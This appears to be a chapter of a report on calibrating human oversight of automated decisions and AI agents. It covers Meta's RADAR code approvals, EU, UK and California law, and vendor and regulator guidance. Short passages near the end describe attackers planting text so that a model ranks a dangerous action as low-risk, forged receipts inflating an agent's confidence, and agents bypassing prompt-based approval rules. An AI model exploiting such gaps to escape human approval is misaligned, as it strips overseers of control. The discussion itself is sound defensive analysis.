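Meta first used the score during code freezes, periods such as the holiday season when it restricts changes to avoid outages. Before that, experts had listed the parts of the code that were too important to change freely, which amounts to a fixed risk tier. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on past data. The experts' list would have held back 27.3% of all changes and caught 38% of those that caused incidents. A risk score that held back the same number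 of changes would have caught 60.8% of those that caused incidents.

During one winter freeze with the score in use, engineers merged 42% more changes than a year earlier, and Meta had 52% fewer outages. Other differences between the two years could explain part of the improvement. Meta's *The state of the research* (2025) reports that the score let engineers merge more than 10,000 changes during a sensitive period in 2024, with minimal impact on live services.

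But RADAR needs to estimate how risky a change would be without human review, and the score was trained on changes that had normally been reviewed before deployment. If reviewers reliably catch a certain kind of error, it rarely causes an incident, and the model learns that changes with that kind of error are safe. Without a reviewer, those errors could reach users.

### The stages of an automated approval

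To merge without a prior human review, most changes have to pass these checks:

1. The change must be eligible. RADAR excludes open-source code, code covered by US financial-reporting rules and changes that require additional reviews.
2. Its risk score must be below the threshold for its source.
3. A language model reads the code and looks for signs of risk, such as logic errors, security holes and large structural changes. It approves only if every edit falls into a safe category, such as removing unused code or adding tests, and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10.
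4. Automated tests and other fixed checks must give acceptable results.

RADAR can approve a change by itself only if the change passes every check. Otherwise, a human reviewer decides.

The threshold is a percentile. For example, a threshold of 20% admits only the fifth of changes with the lowest scores. It varies with the source of the change:

| Source of the change | Review of each change by the language model | Risk threshold |
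|---|---|---|
| Script that makes the same fixed edit everywhere | No, engineers approve the script once | None |
| AI-generated bulk edits | Yes | Safest 20% |
| AI agent following a runbook (prewritten instructions for one type of task) | Yes | Safest 20%, or 50% for approved runbooks with a strong record |
| Person | Yes | Safest 5% |

Organisations within Meta can replace these defaults with their own. One organisation effectively ignores the score for changes by bots and relies on the language model's review.

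A percentile also doesn't limit the amount of risk. If AI tools made every change twice as likely to cause an incident, and Meta recalculated the percentiles, the safest half would still qualify.

### Separate routes for bots and people

Bots get more generous thresholds than people partly because they repeat similar tasks, so Meta can judge them by their record. Over the previous 60 days, a runbook must have caused no incidents, and people must have reversed or rejected few of its changes. It must also have produced a minimum number of merged changes, though Adams and colleagues do not say how many.

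That number matters because incidents are rare. A runbook that merges ten changes a day merges 600 in 60 days. By the rule of three, 600 changes without an incident show only that the runbook's incident rate is probably below 0.5%, which is about three times the average in Abreu and colleagues' test data. A record without incidents is much better evidence for a runbook that merges thousands of changes.

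Bots can also produce far more changes than people, so RADAR sets a daily limit for each runbook, from 10 to 2,000 changes. After approval, a bot's change waits for a set time before merging, and a person can still reject it during that time.

A person's changes vary more, so RADAR checks whether the author has enough experience and belongs to an on-call rotation, a group of engineers who take turns responding to failures. If the change passes, the author can merge it immediately and have a colleague review it afterwards. A change that passes a stricter set of checks can skip the later review. The author can still choose to wait for a human reviewer before merging.

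### 331,720 merged changes

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them when Adams and colleagues published their results in May 2026. At its peak, it reviewed 25,000 a day. The paper doesn't report how many of the merged changes were never reviewed by a person. That number is smaller than 331,720 if colleagues reviewed some of the changes after they were merged.

Engineers reversed RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and RADAR-reviewed changes caused incidents a fiftieth as often. Both rates are per reviewed change, including changes RADAR did not merge. If all the reversals and incidents came from changes it merged, the rates per merged change would be about 1.6 times as high, making the reversal rate just over half that of other changes and the incident rate about one thirty-first.

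Adams and colleagues also report that RADAR reduced the median time to complete a change by "over 330%", which is impossible because a 100% reduction would bring the time to zero. DX's *what are code reviews even for* interprets the figure as 3.3 times faster, or about 70% less time. The median time changes spent waiting for and undergoing review was 35% lower than with human review. Simple changes may also be quicker for people to review, so RADAR may have saved less time than these comparisons suggest.

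During the rollout, Meta raised the risk threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, and the approval rate reached 60.31%. Adams and colleagues conclude that this did not make the system less safe. However, they report failure rates for all RADAR-reviewed changes together, not separately for those before and after Meta raised the threshold, so the average could hide an increase.

Total failures can also rise even when the failure rate per change is low. Benzinga's *After Meta Went 'AI Native,' Outages Rose 40%* (2026) reports that outages rose by 40% and the time Meta's staff spent on urgent repairs rose by 70%. SmarterArticles' *220 Per Cent More Code* (2026), which summarises a Reuters investigation based on internal documents and interviews, reports that changes to Meta's internal platforms rose by 220%. If these figures cover the same systems and period, outages per change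 fell by more than half, but users still experienced more outages. Neither account shows whether RADAR contributed.

### Low-risk changes fail less often whoever reviews them

RADAR selects changes that are unlikely to fail, so their low failure rate does not show that it reviews code as well as people do. The rate would still compare well if RADAR's language model approved every change it received.

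In Abreu and colleagues' test data, the safer half of the changes caused incidents about an eighth as often as the riskier half, although both had normally gone through human review. This suggests that selection by risk score could account for up to a factor of about eight in RADAR's fiftyfold difference. The rest could come from RADAR's other filters, which favour edits very unlikely to cause an incident, such as corrections to comments, or from RADAR catching errors that people miss. The published figures don't show how much each explanation contributes.

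The reversal rate is less favourable to RADAR, at one third of the rate for riskier changes. If the score predicted reversals as well as it predicts incidents, the same changes would have had about an eighth of that rate under human review, and RADAR would have done worse than people. The score was trained to predict incidents and may be much less useful for predicting reversals, but the data do not rule out that RADAR lets through more minor errors than a human reviewer would.

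Adams and colleagues offer more direct evidence on this problem in a footnote. It reports that experts examined every incident, and they apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. But the experts were judging a hypothetical review after the fact, and the paper doesn't give the number of incidents or the experts' criteria.

A randomised trial would give a clearer answer. Meta could send a random half of the changes that RADAR is ready to approve to human reviewers as well, then compare the two groups' incident rates. If 0.4 in 1,000 of the human-reviewed changes caused an incident, the trial would need about 60,000 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rate twice as high among the others. At RADAR's peak volume, Meta could collect that many changes within a few weeks, though reviewers would have to do about 60,000 extra reviews.

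Meta has already run a smaller trial with the same risk score. In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues randomly assigned 15,794 of the riskiest changes either to normal review or to a process that recommended an additional expert reviewer and warned authors who tried to merge without resolving the risk. With the new process, 9.56% more changes fell below the high-risk threshold, and the time to complete a change rose by only 0.45%. The process changed how people worked, but the trial did not measure incidents, so it does not show whether the process prevented failures.

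Incident rates also don't measure some benefits of human review, such as spreading knowledge of the code among engineers. Adams and colleagues consider this loss acceptable for now because RADAR's changes differ from those people usually review, but warn that it could stop being acceptable as RADAR handles more changes.

### Tests and easy reversal limit the loss

Meta can tolerate some errors by RADAR because it has other ways to limit the damage. Automated tests catch some bugs before a change is merged. *Catching Bugs Before They Land* (Thummala, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses language models to generate more tests for new changes. Meta then releases code in stages, so engineers can detect a failure and restore the earlier version before the new code reaches everyone.

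In the cost rule, easy reversal reduces *L*, the loss from an error, so the system can act with less confidence. Meta applies this idea explicitly in Paraspatki and colleagues' process, where a code change's author can clear a high-risk warning by adding a way to switch the change off safely. Rewind's *Review is the bottleneck now* describes another company's system, in which separate automated reviewers assess how far a failure could spread and how easily engineers could reverse the change.

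Even software changes cannot always be fully reversed. Restoring the earlier code does not make leaked data private again or bring back records that the faulty version deleted.

After a series of outages, Amazon began requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted change, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. Tom's Hardware's *In wake of outage, Amazon calls upon senior engineers to address issues* notes that Amazon had not officially confirmed the cause of every outage. Amazon's Prime Video has also tested a risk score for code changes on past data. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) reports that the score caught 79% of the risky changes, and that 93% of the changes it flagged were risky. Prime Video had yet to test the score during live events.

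Loans, hiring and medical decisions meet fewer of these conditions. A lender can train a risk score on repayment records, but it has them only for the loans it granted, and a default may come years after the decision. It can limit its loss by starting a customer on a small loan. But if it wrongly refuses someone, it may never find out, and the applicant may lose a house or a business. A lender could partly copy RADAR by letting software approve small loans and sending every proposed refusal to a person.

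Hiring is less suitable. An employer learns how well the people it hired perform, but not how well the rejected applicants would have done. Most employers also make too few hires for a reliable score, and managers' ratings are less objective evidence than an outage. A trial period makes a bad hire easier to reverse, but doesn't help a good applicant whom the software rejected.

Medical decisions vary more in how easily they can be corrected. A clinic can easily repeat an unclear blood test, but it cannot undo the growth of a cancer that software missed. Breast screening programs have the records needed to check the software, but interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, can take up to two years to appear, while a faulty code change may cause an outage within hours.

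## When the law requires a human whatever the system's confidence

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, restricts decisions that software makes alone if they significantly affect a person, regardless of the software's confidence level. A lender in the EU therefore needs legal permission to let software refuse loans on its own, even if its risk scores are accurate.

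### Confident refusals under the GDPR

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 online applications a month. Its system decides 900 of them automatically because the model's confidence is very high, approving 700 and refusing 200, and sends the other 100 to staff. If the model is well calibrated, this split may be exactly right under the cost rule.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice usually known as SCHUFA, names three conditions that must all hold for the article to apply:

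- There is a decision about a person.
- The decision rests solely on automated processing.
- It has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

The 200 refusals appear to meet all three conditions. No employee took part in them, and the GDPR's introductory text gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of such a decision. None of the three concerns the software's accuracy or confidence, so if the model is right about 98% of the refusals, the 196 people it correctly refused have the same protection as the four it wrongly refused.

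Article 22 is worded as a right, but the CJEU reads it as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. The lender therefore can't defend its refusals by pointing out that no applicant complained.

The 700 approvals also have legal effects, because they create contracts, so Article 22 arguably covers them too. But people who got the loan have little reason to object.

### SCHUFA: when a score counts as the decision

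The 100 escalated cases can also cause legal trouble, depending on how much the staff rely on the model. SCHUFA is a private German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks and other businesses. A woman identified as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase some entries she said were incorrect.

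SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its method, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

The CJEU rejected that argument. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan, so the CJEU held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22. Otherwise people could lose their right to an explanation, because SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing, and the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

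Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, points out that this conclusion depends on a finding of fact about how banks behave. The same score might therefore be a decision at one bank but only evidence at another that often departs from it.

The case concerned a score from an outside company, but similar reasoning could apply to the lender's own model. If staff see the model's tentative recommendation on the 100 escalated applications and follow it 99 times, a court could conclude that the model decided those cases too. The model escalated these applications because its confidence was low, so almost total agreement suggests that the staff are adding little. High agreement would be less suspicious on easy applications, where a good model and a careful employee should usually agree.

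### Exceptions and the right to a human afterwards

Article 22 permits a fully automated decision in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or carrying out a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights.
- The person has given explicit consent.

The lender could try to rely on the contract exception, but its adaptive design might weaken its case. An applicant could argue that if staff can decide 100 difficult applications a month, they could also check 200 refusals, so automating the refusals is convenient but not necessary. The lender could reply that checking them would make small loans too slow or expensive to offer.

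Relying on national law can also be risky. In the SCHUFA case, the German court had serious doubts about Germany's credit scoring law, partly because the law regulated the use of scores but not their calculation.

Even when an exception applies, the person affected must be able to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

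The GDPR often allows software to decide first and a person to reconsider later. The applicant triggers this escalation, which can catch errors that a confidence threshold cannot. Suppose three of the four people wrongly refused ask for a review because they know of a mistake in their file, and 17 of those correctly refused also ask. Staff then review 20 cases instead of 200 and, if they recognise every mistake, correct three of the four errors. But applicants who don't know why the lender refused them, or have no time to object, benefit little from the right to a review.

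Checking every refusal before it takes effect would also protect them. The lender's staff would then handle 300 cases a month instead of 100. The refusals would no longer be solely automated, provided the staff actually assessed each one.

These rules may change because the European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR, including Article 22. According to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by the digital rights group EDRi, an early compromise text from the member states appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. The member states agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026, but The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament agrees its own. Article 22 applies as it stands until a new law takes effect.

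### The AI Act requires the ability to intervene

The lender will also have to comply with the EU's AI Act, which treats software for assessing people's creditworthiness as high-risk. *Article 14* of the act, in the European Commission's text current as of 27 July 2026, requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

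Oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which it operates. The provider, which develops the system, can build them in or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions and unexpected results
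- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop it safely.

For most systems, none of this requires a person to approve each output. Article 14 would allow the lender's model to keep deciding 900 applications by itself, though Article 22 of the GDPR would still restrict the refusals.

The AI Act matches oversight to the risk of a system and its context instead of to individual decisions, which makes it closer to a risk tier than to adaptive human involvement. A provider could use confidence to select cases for review, but high confidence does not remove the duty to monitor the rest. An employee who saw only the 100 escalated applications would probably not notice if the model began confidently refusing everyone from one town. The lender would also need to check a sample of the automatic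 decisions, or at least track their overall pattern.

It will be hard to establish whether oversight is "effective". *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that it is still difficult to define when an overseer recognises automation bias or understands a system's limits well enough. Technical standards are supposed to make such requirements more concrete.

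Article 14 does require individual approval for remote biometric identification, such as picking a person out of a crowd by their face. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive the two-person check as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum.

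The two-person check applies even if the software reports a match with very high confidence, which makes sense when it searches a large crowd. Suppose it compares 50,000 people with a photograph of one missing person and wrongly matches one person in 10,000. It produces about five false matches and at most one correct one, even though it classifies about 99.99% of people correctly.

If each reviewer confirms 20% of false matches, and their errors are independent, both will confirm only 4%. In practice, the share is higher, because a face similar enough to fool one reviewer is more likely to fool the other.

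These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply to high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with a law known as the AI Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have to meet EU safety rules. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses with the December 2027 date, so the lender has more than a year to prepare.

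### Britain: automated decisions with safeguards

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened its version. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which took full effect on 5 February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Emma Erskine-Fox, a lawyer at TLT, describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards.

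A British lender can now usually let software refuse applicants without needing a legal exception. It must tell applicants about the decision and let them respond, have a person intervene and contest the outcome. If a decision uses sensitive data such as health records, the lender still needs the applicant's explicit consent or another ground in the act.

Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* reports that the government considered the old rules too complex and wanted to remove obstacles to innovation and efficiency. The 200 refused applicants mainly lose the general prohibition, but they keep the right to a human review if they ask for it.

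Under the act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. To judge this, the lender must consider how far the decision depends on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The government can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement, so it could settle whether a particular kind of adaptive review qualifies.

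According to *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the London Office of Technology and Innovation and the law firm Shoosmiths, human review must be timely, competent and more than a token gesture. An employee who approves every refusal within seconds would probably not meet that standard.

The act requires less human involvement in the intelligence services' decisions. These count as entirely automated only if nobody has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. A chance to intervene might therefore be enough even if nobody uses it, much like the waiting period in which engineers at Meta can reject a bot's code change before it merges.

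Police and other law enforcement bodies can withhold the usual safeguards when, for example, telling a suspect would harm an investigation. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The law requires this review without a request because the person cannot ask for one.

### California: no dismissal by software alone

On 30 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law that requires a person to be involved before an employer disciplines or dismisses someone. From 1 July 2027, employers may not rely solely on an automated decision system for these decisions (GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026). Unlike the GDPR, the law has no exception for employees who consent, but a collective bargaining agreement can waive it if the agreement provides other protections.

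An employer that relies "primarily" on such a system must have a person corroborate the decision. If the reviewer cannot corroborate it, or finds the system's output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use that output. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on software and, on request, describe the employee's data that the system used.

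For example, if a warehouse's software is 99.9% sure that a worker has missed her targets, the warehouse still cannot dismiss her on that basis alone. But the law lets the reviewer corroborate the result with the data the software used, which may contain the same error. If a broken scanner failed to record half of her parcels, checking its records would only confirm the mistake. The law also allows the reviewer to look at her finished work or interview her colleagues, which would be more likely to reveal the mistake.

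The National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* notes that the law does not define "primarily relies". An employer could therefore avoid the corroboration requirement by claiming that software was only one factor. But once an enforcement action establishes that the employer used a system for the decision, the employer has to prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it complied with the law.

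The law does not cover hiring. According to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, a broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025 would have covered almost all employment decisions, as well as independent contractors. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed the new law because of compliance costs and potential penalties.

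The four laws involve people at different points:

| Law | Can software decide alone? | What people must do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Only under an exception, if the effects are significant | Review the decision if the affected person asks | May 2018 |
| UK, Articles 22A–22D | Usually, with stricter limits for sensitive data | Review the decision if the affected person asks | 5 February 2026 |
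| California, SB 947 | Not for discipline or dismissal | Corroborate the output before the employer relies primarily on it | 1 July 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, except for actions based on remote biometric identification | Be able to monitor, override and stop the system | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

### Reducing errors or answering to the person affected

Lawmakers can require human involvement to reduce wrong decisions, or because they think people are owed a hearing and someone who answers for the outcome. Only the second reason would still apply if the software never made a mistake.

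When the law requires human review to reduce errors, the system's confidence is relevant. The best argument for using it is that mandatory review can leave people worse off. Suppose software wrongly refuses 2% of creditworthy applicants and staff wrongly refuse 6%. If the law made staff decide every case, 40 more of every 1,000 creditworthy applicants would be wrongly refused, and talking to a loan officer would do little to make up for that. This concern is realistic because people who approve AI agents' actions catch few of the bad ones, although those reviewers were not judging loans.

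However, the cost rule may not protect applicants well enough when a lender applies it, because the lender bears only part of the loss from a wrongful refusal. Suppose such a refusal costs the lender €100 in profit and the applicant €1,900, for example through a lost deposit on a flat. If a review costs €20 and catches every error, the lender gains from reviewing a refusal only when the system's confidence is below 1 − 20/100, or 80%. Counting the applicant's loss raises that threshold to 1 − 20/2,000, or 99%. The lender would therefore not review a refusal at 98% confidence, although the review would on average save the lender and applicant together more than it costs.

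The lender also has no repayment records to check its refusals against. A legal duty to review every refusal can therefore make sense even if its only purpose is accuracy. California's law fits this reasoning because it requires the reviewer to corroborate the software's output. In a press release, Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, justified it partly by pointing to workers whom employers had mistakenly fired because of such systems. Yet the law does not give workers a right to argue their case before dismissal.

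The case for accountability is that people can object to a decision on grounds that have nothing to do with the system's confidence. As the CJEU explains, credit scoring places a person in a group with similar characteristics and assumes that they will behave as the group has. A model might make accurate predictions by using the fact that people in one district default more often. An applicant from that district could accept that the prediction is accurate and still object to being judged by her neighbours' records. She is disputing which facts should count, so she needs someone who can hear her objection, give reasons and change the decision.

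Courts work on the same principle. A judge cannot skip a defendant's hearing because the evidence makes guilt 99% certain.

This argument allows a person to review some decisions after they are made. A prompt hearing after a loan refusal may be enough if the reviewer has the authority to reverse it. The case for a hearing beforehand is stronger when someone faces dismissal from a job, which can end their income immediately. In either case, a reviewer who always confirms the software's decision gives the person neither a real hearing nor much protection against error.

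EU law draws on both reasons. Under the GDPR's introductory text, organisations should minimise the risk of errors, and people have the right to express their point of view and challenge the decision. The lender could meet both aims by using confidence and stakes to choose which refusals staff check first, and by giving every refused applicant a review on request, whatever the model's confidence.

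## What regulators, standards bodies and vendors recommend

Laws such as the GDPR cover only some decisions. A company whose AI agent answers e-mails, changes databases or pays refunds mostly has to decide for itself when the agent must ask a person. Government agencies, cloud companies and advisers have published advice on this, and some call it a best practice or a standard.

Those labels can mean very different things. In rising order of weight, a design can be:

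1. a pattern that vendors or advisers describe
2. a default in widely used products, such as auto mode in Claude Code
3. official guidance from a public authority
4. a consensus standard, which a standards body publishes after interested parties have agreed on the text
5. a requirement that auditors, insurers or courts enforce.

Even an authoritative document supports only the designs it covers. For example, a formal standard that requires a company to manage its AI risks but doesn't mention confidence thresholds doesn't support using them.

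### Singapore's framework for AI agents

In January 2026, Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) launched a guide for companies that deploy AI agents, describing it as the first of its kind (*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, wrote the guide and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies.

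IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) advises organisations to require a person's approval at "significant checkpoints", which can include:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
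- actions the user wants to approve, such as purchases above a certain amount.

The refund shop could not tell from this list whether a clerk should approve the $20 mug refund. The list counts payments as irreversible, which suggests that the clerk should approve every refund. But elsewhere the framework describes an agent that needs approval only for payments above a predefined amount. It gives no method for choosing that amount, whereas the cost rule gave the shop a limit of $250.

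IMDA considers how likely an agent is to make mistakes in a whole use case, not in a single action. It treats an agent as riskier if its task is complex, if it plans its own steps or if it reads untrusted websites. A company can use these factors to set a fixed tier, but not to tell a doubtful $200 claim from a clear one.

The checkpoint for unusual behaviour comes closest to judging single actions. An unusual delivery route is more likely to be a mistake, and the company can measure the route's length without relying on the agent's self-assessment. But the checkpoint catches only errors that look unusual. If the agent often refuses valid claims for the same bad reason, each refusal looks normal and the checkpoint misses it.

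The framework uses the agent's confidence only to inform the reviewer, and suggests including a confidence score in the approval request. IMDA repeated this suggestion in comments to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The framework doesn't tell organisations to check whether the score is accurate, and a reviewer who sees "98% sure" on every request has one more reason to approve without reading.

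### Measuring whether reviewers pay attention

IMDA also recommends regular audits of human oversight. An organisation can track how often reviewers reject or change the agent's actions, because a low rate may mean they approve everything. Very short response times may indicate fatigue or too much trust in the agent. The organisation can also look for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from the norm.

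These measures are easy to collect, but they don't measure how many errors a reviewer catches. Suppose ten of 1,000 requests are wrong. A reviewer who rejects nine of them and approves everything else has an override rate of 0.9%. A reviewer who rejects nine requests at random has the same rate but will usually catch no errors.

Looking for outliers can single out the wrong person. If nine members of a team approve every request within seconds and the tenth reads each one, the tenth is the outlier.

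Response times are better evidence that someone didn't read what they approved than that they did. Someone who approves a long script in one second cannot have read it, but someone who takes five minutes may have been doing something else.

IMDA's framework recommends that organisations test, before deployment, whether an agent asks for approval when it should. The framework does not include planting known errors among the approval requests, which would test whether the reviewer catches them.

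### How one company sorts its IT requests

The framework includes case studies supplied by companies. Dayos, which sells software for automating office work, used its own agent to replace its system for internal IT requests. It scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The scores produced three tiers:

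| Share of requests | Examples | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | The agent proposes a solution and the person who made the request confirms it |
| 30% | Correcting links between systems | The agent proposes a solution and an engineer approves it |
| 10% | Security changes, releases to live systems | People do the work without the agent |

The lowest tier shows how hard it is to judge reversibility. Dayos considers a password reset fully reversible, but if the agent resets a password for an impostor, changing it back does not undo what the impostor has already read. Asking the requester to confirm the reset doesn't help, because the impostor would confirm it.

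Dayos records a confidence score for each action in this tier, and a reviewer checks a selection every two weeks. The company could also use the score to send doubtful requests to an engineer before the agent acts, but the case study does not mention such a rule.

### Guidelines for Singapore's banks

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, they apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. The requirements for oversight and risk management systems take effect in October 2027, and those for controls over an AI system's life cycle in October 2028.

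The consultation draft included human oversight among the life-cycle controls. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* explains that institutions were to apply these controls in proportion to the risk of each use of AI. If the final version still includes human oversight among these controls, banks have until October 2028 to comply with it.

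MAS guidelines are not laws, but how well a bank follows them can affect the regulator's assessment of the bank. Proportionality alone doesn't specify which payments a person must approve.

A paper that MAS published in July covers agents in more detail but has less authority. It proposes Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), which Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) describes as an industry-developed framework. SAFR places a checkpoint between every decision an agent makes and its execution. The agent must declare what it intends to do, and the action cannot go ahead without authorisation and a risk assessment.

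Every action can have a checkpoint without a person approving each one. Fintech News Singapore reports that the framework covers how institutions authorise actions, trigger human review and record decisions. It is meant for agents that take actions such as initiating payments, submitting trading orders or approving credit applications.

Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) describes SAFR as intended to be a "runtime standard", but says it is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of supervisors' expectations, so a bank could ignore it without departing from MAS policy. Although the regulator was involved, SAFR belongs with the patterns that industry describes.

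### AWS: three tiers and a ban on asking the model

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gives its customers design advice in a collection called the Agentic AI Lens. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions by impact and reversibility:

- The agent carries out low-risk, reversible actions by itself.
- It carries out medium-risk actions and notifies an operator.
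- It waits for a person's approval before high-risk or irreversible actions.

AWS lists applying the same oversight to every action as an error, because it either delays routine work or lets serious actions through without proper review. In the middle tier, the action takes effect before anyone approves it, so this tier is not strictly human-in-the-loop. It makes sense only if the operator can still undo the damage after reading the notification.

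AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* is stricter. It lets an agent read data by itself but requires one reviewer's approval for even low-risk changes. An agent could correct a typo in an internal document alone under the tiers above, but would need approval under this baseline. Two pages of the same guide therefore give conflicting advice about the most common kind of harmless action, where approval fatigue is likely to start.

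AWS also advises against relying on a language model to decide which actions need a person if the model sees the same untrusted content as the request. An attacker could plant text that causes the model to classify a dangerous action as low-risk. Fixed rules should determine the final decision, although a model can suggest a classification for the rules to check. The rules can use the type of action and warning signs such as an unusual time of day or a sudden burst of requests.

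The same argument applies to confidence thresholds. If a forged receipt leads the refund agent to classify a claim as valid, it also raises the agent's confidence, so the threshold would not send the fraudulent claim to a person.

But vendors disagree on this point. In OpenAI's Codex, the reviewer is a language model that sees the results of the agent's actions, which can include text from an attacker. Fixed rules don't have that weakness, but they handle context poorly.

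AWS is more specific than IMDA about standing permissions, which let an agent repeat an approved action without asking again. It recommends that each permission be revocable and limited to a particular command or resource, and it rejects permissions that cover all future actions of one type. Many Claude Code users had granted permissions almost that broad.

AWS suggests adjusting the tiers when records show signs of reviewer fatigue, but gives no formula. It sells most of the tools its instructions name. The "BP" in the titles stands for "best practice", a label that reflects AWS's own judgement rather than outside recognition.

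### Gartner: low confidence and high impact as separate triggers

The research and advisory firm Gartner does include confidence. Its August 2026 advice, which ITmedia (2026) published in Japanese, describes four points at which a person can check an agent's work: before an action, during a task, before the output reaches anyone else, and after completion. It then lists five triggers:

- The model or system shows uncertainty.
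- The case concerns a subject that always needs a person, such as a legal matter or a customer complaint.
- The agent tries to exceed its permissions.
- The action exceeds a set limit on its impact, such as a sum of money or an amount of data.
- The case belongs to a fixed share of completed work that people check regardless of risk or confidence.

Either low confidence or high impact is enough to trigger a review, so the list never weighs one against the other. The research designs described earlier have the same weakness.

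Gartner comes close to the cost rule when it recommends requiring approval before an action only if a mistake would cost more than the delay. In the earlier notation, this condition is *L* > *c*, which omits the probability of a mistake. By that test, the shop would review every mug claim, even when the agent is almost certainly right.

The random checks can reveal errors that the agent made with high confidence, which the uncertainty trigger misses. Checking more cases gives a tighter estimate of the error rate. If a company checks 2% of 10,000 completed cases and finds no errors in those 200, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1.5% for the error rate, which is low enough for the mugs but too high for the chairs.

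In a Business Times opinion piece, *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the database vendor MongoDB also includes uncertainty among the factors that should determine oversight, along with customer impact, value at risk and reversibility. Pan argues that banks need evidence of where human checks catch serious problems and where they only cause delay, but doesn't say how to combine the four factors.

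### "Open standards" that anyone can declare

*ESCALATE.md* (2026), a self-described open standard, is a template for a text file listing the actions for which an AI agent needs human approval. The sample file includes production releases, external messages, financial transactions, data deletion, changes to access rights and anything that costs more than $100. If nobody answers within 30 minutes, the agent shuts down.

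The template does not use confidence, and its rules are crude. Every financial transaction needs approval, so the refund agent would have to ask about the mug as well as the chairs, regardless of the $100 limit. If the clerk were away for a while, one unanswered request about a mug could stop the agent entirely.

The file also depends on the agent reading and obeying it. According to *KILLSWITCH.md*, a companion specification, these files are a convention, not software. IMDA recommends enforcing approvals through the system where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" instructions in its prompt.

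Agentik.md's *Knowledge Centre* names Agentik.md as the organisation behind ESCALATE.md and eleven similar files. The code for at least one of them is in a GitHub account called WellStrategic. The ESCALATE.md website doesn't name any standards body that approved the text or any company that uses it. The site offers its own web address for sale under the heading "Own the standard".

The website's claims about the law are also unreliable. It answers the question "What regulations require ESCALATE.md?" by citing the EU's AI Act, which doesn't require this or any other file format. The site also says the act requires human oversight of all high-risk AI decisions from August 2026, but that date no longer applies, and Article 14 mostly concerns systems rather than individual decisions.

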